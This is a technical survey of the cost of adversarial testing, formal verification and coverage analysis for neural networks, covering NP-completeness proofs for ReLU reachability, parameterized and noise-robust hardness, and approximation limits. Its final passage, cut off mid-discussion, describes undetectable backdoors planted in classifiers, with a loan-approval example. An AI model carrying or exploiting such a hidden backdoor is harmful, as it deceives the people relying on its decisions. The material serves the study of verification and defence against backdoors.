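# The computational cost of adversarial testing, formal verification and coverage analysis for large neural networks

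## Testing, proving and measuring coverage: what each does and how its cost is counted

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which training sets from examples. Nobody can check whether a trained network behaves acceptably by reading it line by line, as an engineer might check a program, so other methods are needed. Adversarial testing searches for an input on which the network misbehaves. Formal verification proves that no such input exists within a stated set. Coverage analysis measures how much of the network's internal structure a collection of test inputs has exercised. The computing time these methods need grows with the size of the network, at very different rates.

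### Networks and specifications

In its simplest form a network works in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function:

$$y_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

Work on verification usually uses the ReLU, max(0, z), for σ, which keeps positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Sälzer and Lange (2022) define networks this way in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* and write N(x) for the network's output on input x. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

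Language models are transformers, a more elaborate kind of network that takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. A table turns each token into a vector. At each position, an attention layer compares a "query" vector with the "key" vectors from that position and all earlier ones. It then averages the corresponding "value" vectors, giving more weight to positions whose keys match the query better. An ordinary layered network then processes each position separately. After many rounds of these steps, the model scores every token that might come next, picks one, appends it to the text, and runs again.

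To check any network, one first has to say what counts as acceptable. A specification does this with a set of inputs X and a set of permitted outputs Y, and it requires that

for every x in X, N(x) lies in Y.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) expresses the same thing as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output. The verification problem is then to return either "true" or a counterexample, an input that meets the first condition but whose output breaks the second.

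The standard example is local robustness. Suppose a classifier reads 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits, scores each of the ten digits, and answers with the highest-scoring one. For an image it labels 7, let X be the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε, and let Y be the set of all score combinations in which 7 comes first. The network is locally robust at that image if the specification holds. X is defined by 1,568 linear inequalities (an upper and a lower limit for each of 784 pixels), and Y by nine, one for each rival digit. A verifier can check the rivals one at a time, first whether any image in X gives 3 a score at least as high as 7's, then the same for 4 and each of the others.

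"The answer stays the same" is easy to write as a list of linear inequalities, which helps with proofs. "The reply contains no usable instructions for making a nerve agent" is a much more important requirement on outputs, but it is not such a list. Testers of language models usually leave that judgement to a person or a second model, but a proof would need a formula.

### What a result establishes

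Testing, proof and coverage measurement can give different results even on a very small network. The network N(x) = max(0, 1000x − 999) has one input and one ReLU, and its specification is that the output stays at or below 0.5 for every x from 0 to 1. It violates this only for x above 0.9995, which is one two-thousandth of the interval. A tester who tries a thousand random inputs will miss every violation about 61 per cent of the time. Following the gradient (nudging the input in whichever direction raises the output fastest) doesn't help from most starting points, because the gradient is zero below 0.999. A short proof shows that the specification fails, since the function never decreases and so reaches its largest value, 1, at x = 1. A coverage tool that checks whether tests have switched each ReLU both on and off would report 100 per cent for the two inputs 0.5 and 0.9992, even though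 both satisfy the specification and so don't reveal the violation.

A counterexample is conclusive, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. A search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove that none exist. If the tester drew inputs at random, the empty result does limit how often failures occur when inputs are drawn that way. SoundnessBench, a set of problems from the annual competition for verification programs, contains planted counterexamples that projected gradient descent, the standard gradient-following attack, struggles to find. In the edition that *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes, every problem has a violation, so a program that reports "safe" on any of them probably has a bug. The benchmark appears again, with a second type of network, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition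 (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

A proof, by contrast, covers every image in X, including the infinitely many that nobody will test. Of the techniques that the survey *SoK* (2026) considers for checking fact-checking software, only neural network verification shows whether any input in a declared set can change a component's output. Its result is a certificate rather than a test score. The certificate covers only the property and inputs in the specification. Proving robustness around one picture of a 7 doesn't establish that 7 was the right answer, or that the network is robust around the next picture, which needs its own proof.

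A coverage figure does not identify a failure or rule one out. Its usefulness depends on whether test sets with higher coverage find more errors, which only experiments can determine.

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a specification holds when it does not, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) models a verifier of local robustness as a function that returns 1 for "proved", −1 for "counterexample found" or 0 for "inconclusive". A sound verifier never returns 1 wrongly, and a complete one never returns 0 if given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns 0 is sound. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete because they work with a simplified outer approximation of the network, which is quick to compute but sometimes too crude to decide the case.

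A verifier that is sound in theory can also be unsound in practice, because the definitions above treat weights and pixels as exact numbers, while computers round. A proof about the exact function N applies to the deployed program only if it accounts for this rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that complete methods often rely on sophisticated solvers whose shortcuts may break soundness.

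### Easy problems, hard problems and 3-SAT

Computer scientists sort problems by how the time to solve them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every one.

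The model hard problem is 3-SAT. Its input is a logical formula made of clauses, such as

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d),

and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. 3-SAT is NP-complete: it belongs to NP, and a quick mechanical translation turns any other problem in NP into it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for all of them. ("Complete" here has nothing to do with complete verifiers.) A proof that some new problem is NP-hard, that is, at least as hard as everything in NP, usually consists of a translation in which 3-SAT formulas become instances of the new problem.

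NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short certificates, and co-NP is the class whose no-answers do. "Does an image in X fool the classifier?" is an NP question, because the image itself is the certificate. The opposite question, "Is the classifier robust on X?", belongs to co-NP, because the same image certifies that the answer is no. When the answer is yes, nobody knows of a kind of certificate that is always short. If a co-NP-complete problem had one, NP and co-NP would be the same class, which most theorists doubt. In the worst case, then, a proof of safety may be too long to write down as well as hard to find, so the imbalance between attack and proof is not due only to the limits of present software.

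Whether P equals NP is still an open question, but in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many results had rested for decades. The hypothesis holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, with a computer-checked proof. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof of the refutation, as Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Any lower bound on verification time that assumed the hypothesis therefore rests on a false premise, though the bound itself may still be true, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

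NP-hardness still holds. The new algorithms are faster than exponential but still far slower than polynomial, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96 per cent, down from 97 before the refutation. The algorithms also change nothing in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's own settings to calculate when OpenAI's algorithm stops trying every possibility. The version with the best bound does so only once the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

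That example shows the limits of what can be inferred from growth rates, and those limits apply in the other direction too. NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P and NP differ, every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, but the theory doesn't establish whether those instances are common or ever arise in practice. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could coexist with programs that solve the 3-SAT problems people actually care about. Likewise, a hardness proof for network verification might rest on strange, purpose-built networks, while trained ones could be easier to verify. The proof alone cannot settle whether they are.

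### Two ways to count cost

One way to measure the computation a method needs is by how fast its running time grows with the network's size. If the time grows with the cube of the size, doubling the network multiplies the time by eight. If the time doubles with each additional ReLU, adding a hundred ReLUs multiplies it by about 10³⁰, an increase that no foreseeable hardware could offset.

The other measure is the amount of arithmetic in a particular run, in floating-point operations or FLOPs, each of them one addition or multiplication. Running a network on an input is a forward pass. Since every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, a forward pass costs about two FLOPs per parameter per token, the figure that *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses for transformers. With the letter N now standing for the number of parameters,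 that is 2N FLOPs per token, or two trillion for a model with a trillion parameters. (Some models send each token through only a fraction of their weights, and for them N is the number in use.)

Attention adds some arithmetic that involves no parameters. The formulas in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) put this addition at s/6h of the arithmetic in a layer that does use parameters, where s is the length of the text in tokens and h is the length of the vector at each position. With h at 12,000, a text of 2,000 tokens adds about 3 per cent. A text of 100,000 tokens more than doubles the total, so 2N is a fair estimate for short prompts but much too low for very long ones.

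Gradient-based attacks also need a backward pass, which works back through the network to compute how small changes would affect the loss, a number that measures how close the output is to what the attacker wants. *TESSERA v2* (2026) counts two FLOPs per parameter in a single layer for the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs, and two more for the gradient with respect to its weights. Training needs both gradients, so together with the forward pass it takes 6N FLOPs per token. An attack changes only the input and can skip the weight gradient, so each step takes roughly 4N FLOPs per token. The compute per step therefore grows linearly with model size, and the total also depends on how many steps the attack needs.

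Counting FLOPs also shows why nobody can test every possible input, even among short prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different prompts of exactly 20 tokens, which is about one sentence. A trillion-parameter model uses about 4 × 10¹³ FLOPs to process one of them, so processing them all would take about 4 × 10¹¹³ FLOPs. A machine that performed 10²¹ operations a second would need about 4 × 10⁹² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. With a model a millionth of the size, the same machine would still need about 4 × 10⁸⁶ seconds.

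Agarwal and colleagues observe that a sound verifier that treats the model as a black box, submitting inputs and looking at outputs, must in the worst case query every input in the set, however cleverly it chooses them, because the model might misbehave only on the one prompt left untried. A verifier that reads the weights avoids this bound because it can check a whole region of inputs in one calculation, as the argument about max(0, 1000x − 999) covered every x between 0 and 1. However, deciding exactly whether a ReLU network has a violation is NP-complete.

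## Why exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verification program of the same name and gave a proof, in an appendix, that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. One part of the proof places the problem in NP, which sets an upper bound on its difficulty, and the other translates 3-SAT into it, which sets a lower bound. The result is right, but each part had a gap. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) closed both gaps.

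### The reachability problem

The theorem concerns a yes-or-no question: given a network N, a list of linear inequalities on its inputs and another on its outputs, is there an input x that satisfies the first list while N(x) satisfies the second? Sälzer and Lange call this problem reachability, after the similar question in software verification of whether a program can get from a permitted starting state to a given result.

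To use the question for verification, one puts the unacceptable outputs in the second list, so that a yes-answer means there is a violation. The digit classifier needs either nine such questions, one for each rival digit, or a single question that joins the nine output inequalities with "or". Sälzer and Lange point out in the longer 2022 version of their paper that joining them this way keeps the problem in NP, because a certificate can also record which alternative holds.

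Finding a violation is therefore the reachability problem itself, and proving safety is its complement. If the first is NP-complete, the second is co-NP-complete.

### Guessing the activation pattern

To place reachability in NP, one has to name a certificate for its yes-answers. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern, the record of which ReLUs are on and which are off, which takes one bit per ReLU. Suppose a ReLU receives the total s and passes on y = max(0, s). If the certificate marks it as on, the checker replaces it with

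s ≥ 0 and y = s,

and if the certificate marks it as off, with

s ≤ 0 and y = 0.

Once each ReLU is fixed as either on or off, the problem becomes a list of linear equations and inequalities, because everything else in the network is already linear. The list is about as long as the description of the network, and its unknowns are the inputs, the outputs and all the values in between. Linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether the list has a solution. Any solution contains an input that violates the specification. Conversely, if a violating input exists, running the network on it shows which ReLUs are on, and the list for that pattern has a solution.

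The network max(0, 1000x − 999) has one ReLU and so two activation patterns. Its output must not exceed 0.5 for x between 0 and 1. With the ReLU off, the output is 0, which is within the limit. With it on, the output is 1000x − 999, and a linear program gives a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so the single bit "on" is a complete certificate that the network violates the limit.

The same argument works for any piecewise-linear activation function, because the certificate can record which piece each unit is using. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) traces the method to a 1985 theorem of Sontag's about the logic of real addition. The statement "some input makes this network misbehave" uses only addition, multiplication by constants, comparison and a single "there exists", and Sontag's theorem shows that deciding whether statements of this form are true is in NP.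 On this view, the proofs of NP membership from the past decade of verification research are special cases of Sontag's theorem.

A network is safe when the linear program for every activation pattern has no solution. Any single pattern is easy to rule out, because a linear program without a solution always has a short refutation, which is a weighted sum of its inequalities that gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and no known method always combines their refutations into a short proof.

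### Why the input alone was not enough

Katz and colleagues used what looks like a simpler certificate, the violating input itself. Their checker runs the input through the network and tests the output. This is quick relative to the length of the input, but they gave no argument that the input could be short. The theorem is about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and even a fraction can have a numerator too long to write down.

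A camera image has a short, exact description, since a 28-by-28 picture with 256 shades of grey fits in 784 bytes. Constraints on real numbers don't always have solutions that can be written this way. The equation x² = 2, for example, has two solutions, but neither can be written exactly as a fraction or a finite decimal. A proof that verifying ReLU networks is in NP therefore has to show that whenever the constraints have a solution, they have one with a short, exact description.

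An activation pattern avoids the problem of certificate length because it always has exactly n bits, one for each ReLU. Once the pattern is fixed, the constraints form a linear program with rational coefficients. By a standard theorem, if this program has a solution, it has one made of fractions of polynomial length. Sälzer and Lange concluded in 2022 that a short violating input therefore exists whenever any violating input does, so the violating input is a valid certificate, as proposed in 2017.

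### Turning a formula into a network

To prove hardness, one takes an arbitrary 3-SAT formula and builds a network that can produce a certain output only if the formula is satisfiable. Wurm's construction does this in three stages. As an example, take the formula

(a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c),

which has three variables and two clauses. The network has one input for each variable, $z_a$, $z_b$ and $z_c$, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The obstacle is that the inputs are real numbers, so nothing stops somebody from entering 0.5, and the network must not reward that.

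The first stage computes a value for every literal, meaning a variable or its negation. For a and "not a" the values are

$$\alpha_a = 2\max(0,\,z_a-\tfrac12) - 2\max(0,\,z_a-1)$$

$$\alpha_{\neg a} = 2\max(0,\,\tfrac12-z_a) - 2\max(0,\,-z_a)$$

$\alpha_a$ is 0 until $z_a$ reaches ½, then rises to 1 at $z_a$ = 1 and stays at 1. The value for "not a" is 1 until $z_a$ reaches 0, then falls to 0 at $z_a$ = ½ and stays at 0. Each value needs two ReLUs, one to start the slope and one to stop it, so each variable needs four and the three variables need twelve.

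The second stage handles clauses. For each clause the network adds up the values of its three literals to get a sum s, then computes

$$\gamma = \max(0,\,s) - \max(0,\,s-1),$$

which equals s as long as s is at most 1, and equals 1 above that. A clause with two or three true literals therefore counts once. This takes two ReLUs per clause, or four here.

The last stage is a single ReLU that adds up the clause values to give the output M. The sum is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Besides its inputs, the network has 12 + 4 + 1 = 17 nodes. In general, a formula with n variables and m clauses needs 4n + 2m + 1.

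| Input $(z_a, z_b, z_c)$ | Sum for "a or b or not c" | Sum for "not a or b or c" | Output M |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| (0.9, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.8 + 0 + 0 = 0.8 | 0 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 |

The assignment in the top row satisfies the formula, and the output is 2. Changing c to false makes the clause "not a or b or c" false, and the output drops to 1. Without the cut-off at 1, the two true literals in the other clause would bring the total back to 2, the same output as for a satisfying assignment. At (½, ½, ½) every literal has the value 0, so the output is 0.

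The input (0.9, 0.3, 0.6) gives a lower M than (1, 0, 1), the Boolean input it rounds to. No fractional input gives a higher M than the Boolean input it rounds to. Rounding sends every coordinate above ½ to 1 and every other coordinate to 0. If a clause is false after rounding, all three of its literals are false. If a false literal is a plain variable, its coordinate was at most ½, and if it is a negated variable, its coordinate was above ½. In both cases the literal's value in the network was already 0 before rounding, so the clause contributed nothing to M at the original input. Each of the other clauses contributes at most 1, so M at the original input is no larger than the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies.

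M therefore reaches m, the number of clauses, exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise never exceeds m − 1. For the 17-node network, the reachability question is whether some input makes M at least 2, and the answer is yes exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Wurm also adds a ReLU, max(0, M − (m − 1)), which outputs 0 on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Proving that this larger network always outputs 0 is therefore as hard as proving that a formula has no solution, which is a co-NP-complete problem.

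The translation takes time proportional to the length of the formula. A formula with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses becomes a network of 3,601 nodes, which is tiny by current standards. A polynomial-time exact verifier for ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which would prove that P equals NP. Basu and Sabin (2026) write in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets would be at risk if AI solved P versus NP.

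The network is larger than the formula only by a constant factor, so the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied that worst-case verification time is exponential in the number of ReLUs. The hypothesis has been refuted, so the reduction shows only that verification is NP-hard.

Katz and colleagues had built a similar network in 2017, and fractional inputs were where it went wrong. Their clauses took the inputs directly, with 1 − x for "not x". If every input is ½, the literals in any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true whatever the formula. They knew that they had to exclude such inputs, and for each input x they added a small piece of network computing

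$$\max(0,\,\varepsilon-x)+\max(0,\,x-1+\varepsilon)$$

for a very small ε, with the requirement that the result lie between 0 and ε. They believed that only values of x near 0 or 1 would pass. In fact every x from 0 to 1 passes, as Sälzer and Lange pointed out, and x = ½ gives exactly 0. As written, the translation turned even contradictory formulas into yes-instances. Sälzer and Lange's replacement computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is the distance of x from ½, less ½. Between 0 and 1 this is zero only at the two ends, and in fact no other real number makes it zero. Katz and colleagues repaired the construction in a different way in a later version of their paper.

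### Simpler networks are still hard

Sälzer and Lange showed that the difficulty depends on neither stacked layers nor carefully chosen weights. To prove hardness for a single hidden layer, they ask whether a network with n inputs, each between 0 and 1, can output n/2. The network adds up how far each input is from ½ and subtracts a penalty for each false clause. The distances add up to n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and any penalty lowers the output below n/2.

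For the formula above, this construction uses eight hidden ReLUs, two for each of the three distances and one for each of the two clauses. The target is 1.5. The satisfying input (1, 0, 1) reaches it, while (1, 0, 0) incurs a penalty of 1 and gives 0.5, and (½, ½, ½) gives 0. Each input has its own lower and upper limit, so the input constraint is a box, as in local robustness.

The problem stays NP-hard even when every weight and bias must be zero, a fixed positive rational number or a fixed negative one, such as 0, 1 or −1. This result is for networks with eight layers, so it doesn't establish hardness for networks that have both these restricted weights and a single hidden layer. It does show that rounding a network's weights to a few simple values doesn't remove the NP-hardness in general. Removing connections doesn't either, because the problem is also NP-hard for networks in which no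 unit has more than two incoming connections with non-zero weight.

Sälzer and Lange conclude that practical networks easily meet the requirements for hardness. They are right in the sense that a network with many ReLUs and weights of both signs belongs to a class that contains hard instances. But the construction does not establish whether training ever produces one of those instances.

### Few ReLUs, and three hundred

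Exact verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is capped at a constant k. A verifier can solve one linear program for each of the at most 2ᵏ activation patterns. Because 2ᵏ is also a constant, the total time is polynomial in everything else, including the number of inputs and weights. A network with ten ReLUs needs at most 1,024 linear programs, even if it has a million inputs. The maximum passes a million with 20 ReLUs and 10¹⁵ with 50, so the polynomial bound is useful in practice only when k is small.

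Only ReLUs whose state can change within the permitted set of inputs add patterns to the search. If a ReLU is on for every permitted input, it passes its total along and the program can treat it as linear. The 17-node network has 2¹⁷ = 131,072 conceivable patterns. But with inputs between 0 and 1, half of the twelve ReLUs in its first layer never switch on. The other six form three pairs, and exactly one ReLU in each pair is on, unless the input is exactly ½, when neither is. Apart from those boundary cases, the first layer has 8 possible patterns rather than 4,096, and they correspond to the eight ways of assigning true and false to a, b and c. Searching through these patterns is the same as searching through truth assignments, so verifying the network is at least as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied.

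Katz and colleagues tested their program on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn. Each network also has six hidden layers, with 300 ReLUs in total.

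A network with 300 ReLUs is small enough to run on board an aircraft, but it has 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a follow-up paper, describes the naive method, which in the worst case solves a linear program for each pattern. At a billion programs a second, that would take more than 10⁷³ years.

The actual proofs took far less. One of the properties is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied in about three and a half hours. Their program split the problem into two cases, one with a given ReLU on and one with it off, 23,940 times in total, or about 570 times per network. They report that after splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the program could often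 work out the states of the rest from the linear constraints.

None of this conflicts with NP-completeness, which concerns the worst case. The proof uses networks constructed to encode logic formulas, not networks trained on data. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow accordingly treats a proof of NP-completeness, which once seemed a good reason to give up, as a starting point for trying other approaches.

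The aircraft networks do not show that trained networks are easy to verify, either. The program ran out of time checking that one network never advises a sharp turn when the vertical separation is large, and it failed to finish on 4 of the 45 networks for another property. Those failures may reflect the limits of a 2017 program rather than any hardness in the networks. Its successes were on small networks, with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each.

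## Whether the hardness survives small inputs, random noise and approximation

Theorems now address verification with few inputs, with random noise in the weights and with approximate answers, and none of these features makes it easy on its own. The hard networks in the NP-completeness proof encode logical formulas and have exact weights, so the networks people use might have been easier to verify. An aircraft controller may have only five inputs, training leaves some randomness in the weights, and many users would accept an approximate answer.

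### Few inputs

With few inputs, most activation patterns never occur. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a line if the network has two inputs and a plane if it has three. In d dimensions, n such boundaries make at most about $n^d$ pieces. A hundred lines cut a plane into at most 5,051 pieces, whereas a hundred ReLUs have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, conceivable patterns. Inside each piece the first layer is linear, so the ReLUs of the second layer again have flat boundaries and cut the piece into at most about $n^d$ smaller ones. A network with d inputs and ℓ layers (counting the output layer), each at most n units wide, therefore has at most about

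$$n^{(\ell-1)d}$$

linear regions. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give an algorithm that lists the regions and solves linear programs on each. Its running time is this number times a polynomial in the length of the problem's description.

For n = 100 and ℓ = 3, the formula gives 10²⁰ at d = 5. At d = 3,072, the number of values in a 32-by-32 colour image, it gives 10¹²²⁸⁸. The second figure greatly overstates the work, because a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs has at most 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, activation patterns. The region bound is useful only when there are few inputs compared with ReLUs. For the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, it gives about 10⁵¹ regions, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. But the 2017 proofs of the "clear of conflict" property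 took only about 570 case splits per network, so the bound poorly predicts the work a particular network needs.

The difficulty is that d sits in the exponent. With three layers and five inputs, doubling the width multiplies the bound by 1,024. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time

$$f(d)\cdot N^{c},$$

where N is the length of the description and c is a constant that does not depend on d. The factor f(d) may be enormous, but it stays the same as the network grows. One question about networks with a single hidden layer does have such an algorithm, namely whether two different inputs ever give the same output. It takes $(d+1)^d$ times a polynomial, and at d = 5 that first factor is 7,776.

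In 2025, it was an open problem whether verification has a similar algorithm. Froese and colleagues showed that verification is W[1]-hard even with one hidden layer. A fixed-parameter algorithm for it would therefore give one for a large class of problems that specialists believe have none, such as finding k people who are all friends with one another, with k as the parameter.

Their proof uses a version of that search in which the people belong to k groups and the solution must take one person from each. The network has one input per group. Each person has a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of people have the same sum. Suppose three groups have the numbers 1 and 2, 4 and 8, and 13 and 21. The output gains one point for each input that matches a number in its group, and one point for each pair of inputs whose sum equals the sum of two friends' numbers. The inputs 2, 4 and 13 earn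 three points for matching numbers in their groups, and their pairwise sums 6, 15 and 17 earn three more if all three people are friends with each other. The largest possible output is 6 if such a trio exists and at most 5 otherwise. This encoding needs only k inputs, however many people the groups contain, whereas the 3-SAT encoding needs a separate input for every variable and so cannot be used to prove hardness for networks with few inputs.

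Froese and colleagues also concluded that listing the regions is essentially the best possible method, because no algorithm's exponent can grow more slowly than d. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026, a month after the paper's date. Listing the regions may still be optimal, but the theorem, though correct as a conditional statement, no longer shows this. The translation remains valid, so any verifier that beat the bound would also give a much faster search for mutual friends. The proofs of NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness do not use the hypothesis. Even under the hypothesis, nobody had ruled out cutting the exponent by a constant factor, and halving it would reduce 10²⁰ steps to 10¹⁰.

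### One input, or four units per layer

If both the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed, the region-listing algorithm runs in polynomial time. Fixing only the number of inputs isn't enough, because Froese and colleagues prove NP-hardness for networks with a single input and unlimited depth. Their proof packs many choices into one number. For a logical formula with 100 variables, the input 71405, read as 07, 14 and 05, can stand for setting variables 7, 14 and 5 to true. Each of the early layers reads one two-digit block, and the later layers check whether these choices satisfy the formula.

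Verification also remains hard when layers are narrow. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) that it is NP-complete for networks with four inputs and at most four units in any layer. In the proof, the inputs store a simple computer's memory as base-4 digits, and successive blocks of layers carry out its steps. If one fixed block can repeat without limit, no algorithm can always decide whether the network ever reaches a forbidden output. Networks one unit wide are easy to verify, and width two is an open problem.

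The authors infer that the cost of verification grows with depth rather than width. This applies to the worst case, and their construction stretches distances between inputs by a factor of four at each simulated step, which designers can avoid. They expect, but have not proved, that repeated blocks that never stretch distances would escape the most extreme results.

### Approximate answers

Even estimating a network's largest output over the permitted inputs is NP-hard if the estimate must be guaranteed to be within a fixed factor of the true value, however large that factor is. For some networks, the maximum is either exactly zero or positive, and deciding which is already NP-hard. An estimate within any fixed factor, even a million, must be zero in the first case and positive in the second, so computing it would also decide which case holds.

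That argument depends on the special role of zero, and an engineer might care more about absolute error. Bournez and colleagues also show that estimating the worst-case output to within any fixed absolute error below ¼ is NP-hard for width-4 networks whose outputs lie between 0 and 1.

The paper also proves that the problem remains NP-complete when the verifier has some freedom in borderline cases. The verifier must report a problem if some output comes within a distance δ of the forbidden region, and must report safety if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. The result holds at width six for the common smooth activation functions, including tanh and the GELU used in many language models, but the proof does not extend to attention.

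These results limit what a relaxation can guarantee. A relaxation quickly computes an upper bound on the output, and if that bound is acceptable, the proof is finished. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time relaxation can come within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network. A relaxation could still be tight enough on the networks people want to verify.

### Random noise on the weights

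The simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time on some carefully built problems, but these worst cases rarely matter. Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that slight random changes to a problem's numbers make the method fast on average. Their approach, called smoothed analysis, lets an adversary choose the problem and then adds noise. If hard verification problems also depended on exact coincidences among the weights, noise would make them easy.

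*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that verification can remain hard after random noise is added to a network's parameters. An adversary first picks a network with weights and biases between −1 and 1. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is then added to each weight and bias, and the result is rounded and kept between −2 and 2. Unless NP is contained in BPP, no sound and complete verifier has an expected running time that is polynomial for every starting network. This holds even for σ = 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, and for networks with a single hidden layer in which no unit has more than three incoming connections.

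BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third. Repeated runs can make that probability as small as needed. Most theorists believe that BPP does not contain NP, which would imply P ≠ NP. The proof needs this assumption, rather than just P ≠ NP, because the noise makes the procedure random.

In an ordinary translation from 3-SAT, a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one may differ by a single clause. The output then differs by a fixed amount, while the combined effect of noise on all the weights grows with the size of the network and eventually swamps it. Soltanalian avoids this by starting from a theorem of Håstad's. It is NP-hard even to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. His network uses four ReLUs per clause (plus one that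 plays no part in the logic), and for a formula with m clauses its largest output is

$$\frac{m - u}{3},$$

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

For a formula with 600 clauses, the network's maximum output is 200 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 180 if a tenth of the clauses must fail. The verifier must decide whether the output can exceed 190, so the true maximum is at least 10 away from the threshold in both cases. At σ = 2⁻¹¹, the proof's bound on how far the noise moves the output averages about 5.4. This distance and the bound both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, m, so the distance stays larger than the average bound in larger networks. The chance that noise changes the correct answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$, which is below 10⁻³² for 600 clauses. A verifier that was fast on noisy networks could therefore be used to solve an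 NP-hard problem by translating the formula into a network, adding the noise, and running the verifier with a time limit.

Soltanalian's numerical checks illustrate why the large gap matters. He joined up to 128 small networks and measured how much noise his guarantee could tolerate half the time. As the number of networks grew, the tolerance stayed near 0.0011 when every network contributed to the gap, but fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one did.

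The theorem concerns networks that an adversary chooses before noise is added. Training differs from adding noise to such a network, and it could produce features that make verification easier. Soltanalian acknowledges this and lists wide margins and a small number of ReLUs with undecided states among the possibilities his result does not rule out.

### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

A dishonest developer could also make a network hard to check on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a hidden backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision by slightly altering an application. The company then sells customers advice on which digits of the loan amount to change.

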